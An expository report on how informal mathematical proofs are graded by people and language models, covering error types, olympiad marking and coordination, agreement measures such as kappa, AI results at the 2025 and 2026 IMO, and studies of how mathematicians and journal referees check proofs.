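# Grading informal mathematical proofs without formal verification

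## What grading an informal proof involves and how graders are measured

An informal proof is a mathematical argument written in natural language and symbols for a human reader. Almost all proofs in textbooks, olympiad solutions and research papers are informal. Grading one means deciding whether the argument establishes the theorem, and sometimes also how many marks it earns or whether a journal should publish it. Teachers, competition markers and referees have long done this, and language models now do some of it because models write far more proofs than experts can read. In this report, "grader" means either a person or a model.

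In a formal proof, the theorem and every step are written in a programming language such as Lean. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step, and according to Lean's reference manual, it does nothing else.

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026) recalls this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in that form. Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect readers to supply, so a grader has to judge whether those steps can be supplied.

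### A true theorem with an invalid argument

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, went line by line through four student arguments for one small theorem: for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. One of the arguments runs roughly like this:

> Suppose n² is three times some integer x. So 3 divides n². But n² is just n · n, so n · n = 3x. Hence 3 divides n.

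Every sentence is correct, but the earlier ones do not support the last. Selden and Selden remark that filling this gap would amount to proving the theorem. If 3 is replaced by 4, the argument reads just as smoothly but its conclusion is false, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. The same reasoning therefore does not prove the conclusion for 3.

Another student supplied the missing step. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and neither is a multiple of 3. So n² can be a multiple of 3 only when n is. The same method fails for 4, as it should, because (4k + 2)² is a multiple of 4 although 4k + 2 is not.

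A correct final answer does not show that a proof is valid, and neither does the truth of the theorem. For example, a pupil who cancels the two sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) makes the same point about competition mathematics, where a solution can reach the correct answer through unjustified claims or subtle errors. Many proof problems also have no final answer to compare.

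### Gaps, slips and fatal errors

A gap is a step that the written argument leaves unjustified, whether or not someone could justify it. A fatal error is a mistake that breaks the argument and cannot be fixed with a small correction. A flaw can be both, like the missing step in the student's argument above.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts distinguish fatal from recoverable errors in 888 proofs written by language models. Fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A reader can repair recoverable errors, such as a notation slip, a minor algebraic mistake or a small omitted justification, without changing the proof's strategy. The experts had to read past the first error because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before a fatal one.

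One of the annotated proofs contains both kinds of error. It sets out to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. The fifth step mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, which is recoverable. The ninth step makes a fatal error by concluding that the circle is shortest when the proof has shown only that a shortest curve, *if one exists*, must be a circle. The same kind of reasoning would show that 1 is the largest positive integer, because if N is the largest, then N² cannot exceed N, so N = 1. That argument fails because there is no largest integer. Mathematicians have proved that a shortest curve does exist, so the gap in the circle proof can be filled, but filling it takes a substantial argument.

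Minor slips are easy to miss. The valid student proof above contains one. The student calls 3k a *positive* multiple of 3, so the cases 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 begin at 4 and 5, and the proof never covers n = 1 or n = 2. Letting k be zero fixes this. Selden and Selden repeat the slip in their own commentary and count the argument as a proof, which seems right.

Grading a proof therefore lies between checking a number and judging an essay. Anyone, or any short program, can compare a number with an answer key, while two competent readers can disagree about an essay indefinitely without either being wrong. A proof has a definite standard, which is whether each step follows, and disputes about proofs tend to end. Drawing on their experience rather than a measured sample, Selden and Selden describe how two mathematicians who disagree go through the disputed passage together and write it out in more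 detail, until they accept the longer version or find a mistake they cannot fix. Fixed definitions help because nobody can reopen the argument by disputing what "multiple" means.

Graders need expertise for that expansion. Authors write for an idealized reader, but actual readers know different things, so checking a proof often means constructing small proofs that the author left out. Graders also need a shared sense of what an author may omit. For example, the valid proof above relies on the fact that every integer leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and no sensible grader would ask for a proof of that.

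This shared sense is surprisingly hard to turn into a rule. In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami tries definitions based on formal proof. If a gap is any step without a written-out formal derivation, almost every published proof is full of gaps. If a gap is a step for which no formal derivation is possible, the definition lets far too much through. Researchers have formally derived the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes spread among large numbers, so a "proof" that jumped from the axioms to that theorem in a single line would count as gapless. Requiring that an expert be able to formalize the step *routinely* leaves "routinely" undefined, and when Hamami wrote, such translation was almost never routine. Hamami instead ties validity to the standards of a particular mathematical practice. For example, Euclid's readers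 accepted steps read off a diagram where modern readers see gaps.

Hamami also borrows the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps by their cause. The author may have worked out the steps and omitted them because readers can easily reconstruct them, may never have checked that the steps work, or may have had in mind a chain of steps that is not a proof. All three can produce the same "it follows that" on the page, so the grader usually has to try filling the gap to find out which it is.

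Kong and colleagues tried to write down part of the convention by telling the models they could cite well-known theorems, with a Wikipedia page as the rule of thumb, but not results from papers beyond school and early undergraduate teaching. This restriction is awkward for a benchmark that includes doctoral qualifying questions, and it leaves much to the grader's judgment.

### The scales in use

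The simplest scale has two values, valid and invalid, but it still requires a decision about how to classify proofs with small faults. Kong and colleagues score a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors of either kind, although their paper says that recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. Read strictly, these rules would fail the student proof that omitted n = 1 and n = 2.

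Olympiad markers give whole marks from 0 to 7, with partial credit for progress. Researchers often reduce these marks to pass or fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) treats 6 and 7 as a pass and anything lower as a fail. The model graders in that study choose among four marks: 0 for incorrect, 1 for partial, 6 for almost correct and 7 for correct. They cannot award the marks from 2 to 5, which human markers often use. If a human marker gave a proof 4 and the model gives it 6, the model has wrongly passed it.

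In research mathematics, the referee's recommendation serves as the grade. *First Proof* is a series of tests in which AI systems attempt unpublished research problems. In its second round, documented in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians rated solutions as "essentially flawless" or recommended minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. When a solution contained an error or gap, the organizers asked the referee whether they would trust a mathematician who knows the area to fix it without the referee checking the correction. If so, the recommendation was minor revisions; otherwise it was major revisions. The choice between the two therefore depended on whether the correction needed checking, not on how large the error looked. Scientific American reported that some answers were still borderline.

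A scale can also penalize incorrect solutions for wasting graders' time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round, an incorrect solution could score below zero, lower than a blank page or an openly partial result, which scored zero for correctness. The survey warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Measuring a grader

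To measure a grader, researchers take proofs that experts have already judged and compare verdicts. With two possible verdicts, four counts carry all the information. Suppose that 30 of 100 proofs are valid, and that a grader accepts 95% of the valid ones and 40% of the invalid ones. The expected counts, fractions included, are these:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | a = 28.5 | c = 28 | 56.5 |
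| Grader rejects | b = 1.5 | d = 42 | 43.5 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from this table. The last column shows a "grader" that rejects everything unread.

| Measure | Formula | This grader | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (share of valid proofs accepted) | a / (a + b) | 95% | 0% |
| True negative rate (share of invalid proofs rejected) | d / (c + d) | 60% | 100% |
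| Precision (share of accepted proofs that are valid) | a / (a + c) | 50.4% | undefined |
| Raw agreement | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 70.5% | 70% |
| Kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.44 | 0 |

Raw agreement barely distinguishes a grader that accepts nearly every valid proof from one that doesn't read the proofs at all. For example, Grayzel found that in a sample of 200 olympiad solutions, a grader that failed every solution would agree with the human verdict 71.5% of the time.

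Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the raw agreement, here 0.705, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the experts gave their verdicts independently, each at their own acceptance rate. The grader accepts 56.5% of proofs and the experts accept 30%, so by chance both would accept 0.565 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17 of the proofs and both would reject 0.435 × 0.70 ≈ 0.30. The sum, pₑ, is about 0.474, so kappa is (0.705 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

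Precision matters most to someone who wants to use the accepted proofs. In this example, only about half of them are valid, even though the grader accepts 95% of valid proofs. Precision also depends heavily on the proportion of valid proofs in the set. If 70 of 100 proofs are valid, 85% of the proofs this grader accepts are valid. In a hard problem set with only 5 valid proofs in 100, the figure drops to 11%. Kappa also falls, from 0.60 in the easy set to 0.12 in the hard one, so kappas from different collections of proofs are not directly comparable. The true positive and true negative rates do not depend on the proportion of valid proofs, though they can still change if the errors become subtler. Kong and colleagues combine the two rates into a "balanced F1", the harmonic mean 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which is 0.74 for the grader in the example and zero for one that rejects everything.

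Marks from 0 to 7 need a measure that treats a near miss differently from a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa does this:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs to which the expert gives mark i and the grader mark j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The 49 is 7², the largest possible squared difference, so confusing a 0 with a 7 counts 49 times as much as being one mark off. If an expert marks four proofs 0, 0, 7, 7, a grader who gives 1, 0, 6, 7 matches only half the marks exactly but scores 0.98. A grader who gives 0, 0, 7, 0 matches three of the four but scores 0.50, because the one mismatch is a 0 for a perfect proof.

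The threshold for a good kappa is largely a convention. Grayzel calls values around 0.7 "substantial", following a 1977 scale whose cut-offs rest on its designers' opinion. Ospanov and colleagues set a minimum of 0.70 for weighted kappa, a figure taken from automated scoring in general education, and say it is not a universal rule. They also report bias, the average of the grader's mark minus the expert's, so a positive value means the grader is lenient. Correlation alone can hide bias, because a grader who gives every proof exactly two marks more than the expert still correlates perfectly with the expert.

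All of these measures take the expert's verdict as the truth. Grayzel warns that agreeing with human grades does not certify that a proof is correct, and a grader that misses the same errors as the experts will score well. A grader can also reach the right verdict by luck, by rejecting an invalid proof over a fault that is not there. Meta-verification checks whether the faults a grader reports are real and whether they justify its mark. Kong and colleagues use another model to do this by comparing the grader's explanation with the experts' notes. They give the grader half a point for rejecting an invalid proof for the wrong reason and nothing for a wrong verdict.

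## How olympiad proofs are marked and how far markers agree

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to seven marks, so a perfect score is 42. Two groups read every script. The team's own leaders hope for a high mark, while coordinators, the markers provided by the host, aim to treat all countries alike. The two groups then meet and agree on the official mark.

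### Writing the marking scheme

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a chief coordinator directs the drafting of a marking scheme for each problem, starting before any student has seen the problems. The Jury, which consists of all the team leaders and a chair, approves each scheme. The leaders therefore vote on the marking rules before they argue for their own students' marks.

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, gives a coordinator's view of the drafting. The coordinators first try the problem themselves, then meet to discuss which solutions students might find and which partial results deserve marks. They have no scripts to look at yet, and vEnhance counts this among the hardest parts of the job.

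Problem 5 in 2024 took them most of a day. In the problem, a snail called Turbo must cross a grid from the top row to the bottom. One monster hides in every row except the first and last, and no two monsters share a column. Hitting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across, which is three.

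The easy case is when Turbo walks along the second row and finds its monster away from the edge of the grid. He can then pass it on the left or right, go down to the third row and move into the cell below the monster. The third row's one monster cannot block both routes, and the rest of the first monster's column is clear, so he gets through by the third attempt. This idea earned one mark out of seven, and the main idea for the harder case, where the monster is at the edge, earned another. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

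The coordinators were lucky with this problem, because they could prove that every optimal strategy follows one pattern and so could plan for nearly anything a student might write. With Problem 3 in 2025, they argued at length over a deduction that, as far as vEnhance knows, no script ever incurred, and they were less prepared for flaws that did turn up. One was a small, fixable slip in counting factors of 2 that made a student's answer too low. Another was an example that worked except at a single value. These are recoverable errors of the kind described in the previous section, and a marking scheme has to decide how many points to deduct for them.

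### Reading the scripts and agreeing on a mark

The leader and deputy leader assess their own students' scripts against the scheme, and the coordinators do the same independently. There is little time for reading. In 2024, the second day's scripts arrived in the afternoon and the meetings began the next morning, so vEnhance read from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. Students write in their own languages, and leaders translate where necessary. Pictures made solutions to the snail problem readable in almost any language. Solutions to the 2025 problem were harder to follow because the reader has to know whether a student is claiming something for some prime, all large primes or all odd primes. Handwriting was often a bigger obstacle than language.

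Two coordinators then meet two representatives of the country, normally the leader and deputy. vEnhance says these meetings are much friendlier than the joke that they are an "organized fight", with leaders as defense attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors. Leaders have to make the best honest case for the student. Many of the 2024 meetings were spent explaining what the two one-mark items covered, using figures from an appendix to the marking scheme. The 2025 scheme was harsh, and vEnhance several times called over the problem captain, who oversees the marking of one problem, to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

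If a leader and the coordinators cannot agree on a mark, the IMO sends the dispute first to the problem captain and then to the chief coordinator. If the leader still objects, the chief coordinator recommends a mark to the Jury, which decides by majority vote. For the host country's own students, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem replace the host's coordinators, with the problem captain's help. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) has a smaller body for late disputes. According to EGMO's *Appeal Committee*, this body's members must follow the approved marking scheme unless the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator permit a change to it, which they may do only in special situations.

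Disputes rarely reach the Jury. vEnhance reports that in 2024 the coordinators never had to consider taking one there. This is weak evidence of how often the first two readings matched, because the official forms record the mark that both sides signed. A leader can change a coordinator's mind by pointing to an overlooked lemma, and the results don't show that the two ever disagreed.

The Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has no such meeting. Graders mark the scripts centrally, and nobody who knows the student argues for their mark. Graders may therefore miss a good idea in a messy script, but a persuasive team leader cannot influence the mark.

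### Two flawed solutions to one problem

IMO marking schemes are confidential, but MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent competitions, has published its own schemes, including one for Problem 1 of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). That scheme may differ from the official one. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum about comparing models with students (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Myers did not know how close MathArena's schemes were to those used for students' scripts.

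Given positive integers k and d, the problem is to prove that all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd n. For example, 101³ in base 202 has the digits 25, 50 and 101, since 101³ = 25 × 202² + 50 × 202 + 101. The number n must be odd because an even n can give digits of 0. For instance, 100³ in base 200 has the digits 25, 0 and 0.

The scheme's first item, which Ospanov and colleagues reproduce, gives one mark for a closed form for each digit. Counting positions from the right and starting at zero, the digit in position i is

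aᵢ = ⌊nᵏ⁻ⁱ / 2ⁱ⌋ mod 2n

The digit in position i is the remainder when nᵏ⁻ⁱ/2ⁱ, rounded down, is divided by 2n. To finish the proof, let rⱼ be the remainder when nᵏ⁻ʲ is divided by 2ʲ. The digit then equals (n·rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) / 2ⁱ. Since n is odd, its powers are odd too, so rᵢ₊₁ is at least 1. Since rᵢ is less than 2ⁱ, the digit is greater than n/2ⁱ − 1. The highest position is k − 1, so every digit is greater than d once n exceeds 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), which is the bound in the reference solution.

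A student might write down the closed form correctly and continue, "nᵏ⁻ⁱ / 2ⁱ grows without limit as n grows, so every digit eventually exceeds d." This error is fatal because the digit is what remains after the quotient is divided by 2n, and that can be zero, as it is for 100³. The student still earns the mark for the closed form, and a strict marker would give nothing more. A more generous marker might notice that the reasoning is sound for the leading digit, where the quotient is already smaller than 2n, and look for a way to credit it under the scheme.

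Another student gives the whole argument but writes only that rᵢ₊₁ "is at least 1", without mentioning that n is odd. A single clause would fill the gap. One marker may give 7, considering the point too obvious to penalize because the problem says that n is odd. Another may give 6 or 5, because this is the only step where n needs to be odd and the marker can't tell whether the student found the point obvious or never noticed it.

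Markers can also differ over how much an early mistake should affect the marks for later steps. Ospanov and colleagues deducted more for faults in the foundations of a proof (in this problem, the work in base 2n) because those faults usually reduce the marks for later steps too. A marker who gives credit for sound reasoning from a wrong formula could give the same proof several more marks.

### How often markers agree

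*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of double-marked proofs discussed here. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or people who had reached the last stages of national selection, marked 5,062 proofs written by language models as correct or incorrect. The proofs covered 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. About a tenth of the proofs were marked by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

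Raw agreement depends on the share of proofs that are correct, which is about 43% in the corpus. If the share were the same among the double-marked proofs, judges would agree 51% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.80.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge errs by assuming that the two judges err independently, each with probability p. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate of 0.904 equals (1 − p)² + p², which gives a p of about 5%.

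The estimate that judges are wrong on about 5% of proofs assumes that their errors are independent, and it is close to the lowest figure compatible with the data. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 9.6% of proofs on which they disagreed add 4.8 percentage points to the average judge's error rate, whether or not errors are independent. Proofs that both judges got wrong raise the rate further, but double marking cannot reveal them. If errors are independent, these are about 0.25% of all proofs. If both judges missed the same well-hidden error in 3% of proofs, the average error rate would be almost 8%.

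Judges may be missing some of the same errors. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. An error that one expert misses is presumably harder than average for the next one to spot. Readers also get little warning from the models, since only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

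Two experts who had no common guidelines and had to mark every proof would probably agree less often than these judges did. Four experienced judges first marked about 300 proofs as a trial, and the team used their disagreements to refine written rules on which omissions a correct proof may contain. Judges had official solutions where these existed, and later a model's list of possible faults. They could also decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

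Exact agreement is much lower on the 0-to-7 scale. Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators independently mark 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. The annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and marks no more than one apart to 85%. Their marks were more than two apart on 6%, or about three solutions. Their average marks differed by only 0.08, so neither was noticeably more lenient. In a separate check on solutions where a model had planted the errors, two experts gave the same mark 51% of the time and were never more than one mark apart.

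Much of the fall from 90% to 58% is probably an effect of the scale, but not all of it, because the proofs and the people were also different. A marker makes one decision to call a proof valid or invalid, but several to give it a mark out of seven. Suppose that a scheme has seven one-mark items, and that two markers agree on each item 95% of the time, with disagreements that are independent and equally likely to go either way. They will agree on all seven items for 70% of proofs, and their totals will match for 72%, because disagreements occasionally cancel out. Real items are not independent, since a flaw in one step can also lose the marks for later steps that rely on it. This may explain the few solutions to which the annotators gave very different marks.

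A coarser scale also hides disagreements. If 6 and 7 count as a pass, markers who give 2 and 4 agree that the proof fails. Markers who give 5 and 6 disagree completely, but such pairs are rarer when most marks are near the ends of the scale, as they were for the snail problem. Ospanov and colleagues chose their target marks at random, which put more solutions in the middle than a hard contest problem would. But they also planted errors to match particular items in the marking scheme, and real students' errors fit a scheme less neatly. It's hard to say whether the first choice lowered agreement more than the second raised it. Partial credit is difficult for model graders too. *RefGrader* describes one that reliably flagged incorrect solutions but had difficulty assigning them partial credit.

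### AI entries at the 2025 and 2026 olympiads

Some weeks before the 2025 contest, Myers wrote that a fair comparison between models and students would need coordinators to mark the models' proofs after the students', on the same problems. Developers would have to arrange this with the coordinators because the IMO's marking schemes are not public. Google DeepMind had its proofs marked officially. In a statement reproduced by Willison, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company was in the "inaugural cohort" whose results the IMO had graded. Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming that it scored 35 marks out of 42 and that graders found its solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow (Dawn, 2025).

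OpenAI's model also scored 35, but OpenAI arranged the marking itself. Three former IMO medalists independently graded each proof, according to a social media announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by AFP (2025). People with that background can judge whether an olympiad proof is valid, but they did not have the confidential marking scheme or the coordinators' shared sense of how many marks to deduct for each small omission. This makes no difference for a complete and correct proof, which gets 7 under any scheme, but it could have changed the mark for a proof with a minor gap. Neither company's model solved Problem 6, so 35 meant full marks on the other five problems. It was also the lowest score that earned a gold medal, so losing one mark would have meant silver.

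Both companies published their proofs, so anyone could check them. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader who had gone through three of the problems expected full marks for both models, although OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 was very repetitive.

Some of the marking that year was much less formal. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the graders, recounts how employees of an AI company brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The post says that describing the opinion of a couple of coordinators as official grading is a misrepresentation at best. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says such marking lacks the confidential scheme, the leaders' input and the discussions among coordinators that keep marks consistent. It also complains that no formal rules governed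 AI participation. Students' zeros are published, but nothing obliged a company to publish its model's zeros.

These objections apply to the informal requests more than to Google's result, which the IMO's president confirmed. But official marking could establish only that the proofs were good. According to AFP, Dolinar cautioned that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* adds that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which no student working alone can do.

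In 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that Xiaohongshu said its own score came from the IMO's "official judging process".

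The process the company describes in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) is close to what Myers had asked for. Firms received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to submit by a deadline and sent their solutions to the organizers for marking. The rules strictly forbade human help during the test, though the IMO's published regulations for 2026 have no clause on AI entries. The companies announced their own scores, so a firm that did badly could still choose not to report its score.

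Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same six problems to four leading models and reported a score of 42 for each model. InternetUA does not say who marked the proofs or what marking scheme they used, so these scores cannot be compared with the coordinators' marks.

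## How mathematicians and journal referees check proofs, and what they miss

The olympiad judges who agreed on nine proofs in ten worked from written rules about what a proof may leave out. Mathematicians who read each other's work rely mostly on training and habit, and they disagree a good deal about some arguments.

### How mathematicians judge an argument

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States read arguments in number theory while thinking aloud. All had refereed for journals, but none specialized in number theory. The first four arguments were the student attempts to prove "if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n" that Selden and Selden had analyzed. Weber presented the other four as submissions to an expository journal. Most participants ran out of time before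 reaching the last two.

| Argument | Accepted | Rejected | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: garbled algebra | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Student: valid apart from skipping n = 1 and n = 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Student: jumps from n · n = 3x to "3 divides n" | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Student: assumes the conclusion | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Published proof about odd perfect numbers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Invalid proof about primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
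| Valid proof about when 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Published proof about when −3 is a square modulo a prime | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Weber wrote the invalid argument about primes to mislead readers, but nobody accepted it as valid. Its theorem, that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1, is true. But the argument includes the false claim that every number of the form 4k + 1 has a prime factor of the same form. 21 is a counterexample, since its prime factors are 3 and 7.

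The eight readers disagreed about the student argument with the missing step. They all saw that the gap could be filled with the standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors, but they didn't know whether the student's course had already covered it. One mathematician reasoned that it couldn't have, because the exercise would then be pointless, and rejected the proof. Another declined to decide without knowing what the student had learned. Seven of the eight accepted the proof that skips n = 1 and n = 2. The eighth rejected it because the first three lines, where the slip occurs, were awkwardly worded.

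Seven of the eight mathematicians began with the structure of each argument, asking what it assumed and whether those assumptions suited that type of proof, and then went line by line. The mathematicians judged 225 statements across all the arguments. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. They at first doubted the other 77 and then accepted them, but proved the statement in only 15 cases. In 33 cases they sketched a reason without working out the details, in 19 they relied on examples, and the other ten fitted no category.

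One participant, for instance, came to the claim that if a is even, 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. He tried a = 2, which gives 10, and read on. The claim is true, because 3² leaves remainder 1 and so does every power of it, but one example doesn't prove it. Weber suggests that such readers may have seen how to turn the example into a proof, or may have been satisfied with being highly confident that the claim was true.

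These readers spent at most 20 minutes on a proof, while a referee has weeks, but referees report similar habits. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos) describes a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience. 43% agreed that when they doubt a statement in a paper, they sometimes check it on one or more carefully chosen examples, then assume it is correct and continue, while 28% disagreed.

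### Different standards or oversights

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research-active mathematicians a single argument from undergraduate calculus that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. The researchers described it as a submission to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal. The argument swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the swap.

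One proof that the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x starts from the rule for integrating powers, which fails for t⁻¹ because it would require dividing by zero. For any other power a, integrating tᵃ from 1 to x gives (xᵃ⁺¹ − 1)/(a + 1), which approaches ln x as a approaches −1. But the theorem is about the integral of the limit, 1/t, and in general that can differ from the limit of the integrals. For example, let fₙ equal n between 0 and 1/n and 0 everywhere else. Every fₙ has integral 1, yet the functions approach 0 at each point, and the integral of 0 is 0. The two are equal for tᵃ because these functions approach 1/t uniformly between 1 and x. The proof leaves out this justification, which would take a sentence or two to add.

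Weber and colleagues report that 29 of the 109 mathematicians (27%) called the argument valid and 80 called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Two of the 109 picked at random would give the same verdict only 61% of the time. That is far below the olympiad judges' 90%, although this argument depends on one contestable step.

Some of the 29 might have missed the swap, so the researchers told participants that a mathematician had criticized the argument for it. They asked whether the criticism was reasonable and whether it was enough to make the argument invalid. More than 80% found it reasonable. But 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument still said it was valid, and about 19 of the 80 who had rejected it said that this fault alone would not make it invalid.

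Participants still disagreed after everyone was pointed to the same step, which suggests that oversight doesn't explain the split. About 43 of the 109 thought the argument could survive the criticism, more than the 29 who had first called it valid. Some of those 43 presumably had other objections. At most five of the 29 seem to have overlooked the problem, though people are reluctant to reverse a verdict they have just given.

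Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto says in *Mathematical proof* (2016) that the data do not support so striking a conclusion. He does think they show a major weakness in the position of Jodi Azzouni, a philosopher who had tried to explain why mathematicians agree so well about proofs.

Giaquinto's caution seems right, because the study tested one argument with one debatable omission. The follow-up question was whether the author had to justify the swap, and a mathematician who knows that some swaps fail can still answer no. An extra sentence would probably have satisfied most of those who objected. Mathematicians also agree almost completely on ordinary proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study by Weber and Czocher in which nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments. More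 than 98% accepted two typical textbook proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples. They split over a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a purely visual one, which 39% accepted.

Both explanations therefore hold in different circumstances. When readers have no agreed rule about omissions, they judge a short argument with a visible gap by different standards. The olympiad judges had such rules, and most of their disagreements came from oversights.

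### What referees check

A mathematics journal usually asks only one referee to check a paper, because the work takes so long. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected 100 technical referee reports. Prestigious journals often ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on a paper's importance, then ask a younger mathematician to check the proofs. Interviewees said a report takes them eight to ten hours on average, though one called 50 hours "not unusual".

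Editors disagree about how much of a paper the referee should check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the 11 who answered this question, six thought the referee should check all proofs in detail and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that he was happy to find a referee who checked some. Their estimates of the time needed ranged from 5 to 80 hours. On average, they thought that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness (61% at top journals and 43% at mid-level ones). These are the impressions of a few editors, and nobody re-examined the papers to see whether the referees had done well.

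Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they look for the outline of the proof and then go to the places where it is most likely to fail, rather than reading line by line. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because he had worked on the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. Referees also slow down when a method looks too weak for the result, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague, and may skip parts that raise no such doubts. Another interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent and "simply believed the second part".

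Referees who read this way let a step pass if it looks plausible and they could fill in the gap if necessary. Greiffenhagen's reports contain two kinds of complaint about other gaps. Sometimes the referee thinks the step is probably fine but that the author has left the reader too much work. Other times the referee has tried and failed to fill the gap, and often can't tell whether the problem is in the proof or in their own understanding. One referee wrote in a second report that he no longer knew why he had objected to a proof the first time.

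*Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020) gives a similar picture, based on interviews with mathematicians about their refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen, the seven interviewees typically compared a paper's results with what they already knew and checked in detail only what surprised them. Still, an author who expects a question about a step has a reason to write it out, and Andersen argues that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds authors can leave on purpose.

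The final standard is therefore looser than "every step is correct". Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, which Greiffenhagen quotes, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy. According to Scientific American, mathematics journals commonly accept proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws.

Refereeing can work very well when the result is famous, but few papers get as much attention as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two referees spent a summer on it, emailing him questions almost daily. Wiles could answer nearly all of them easily, but one from Nick Katz exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles later fixed the flaw with Richard Taylor's help.

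At the other extreme, referees and authors can reach a stalemate, where the referee won't accept the argument but can't find an error in it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that neither believed, and they still could not find a mistake.

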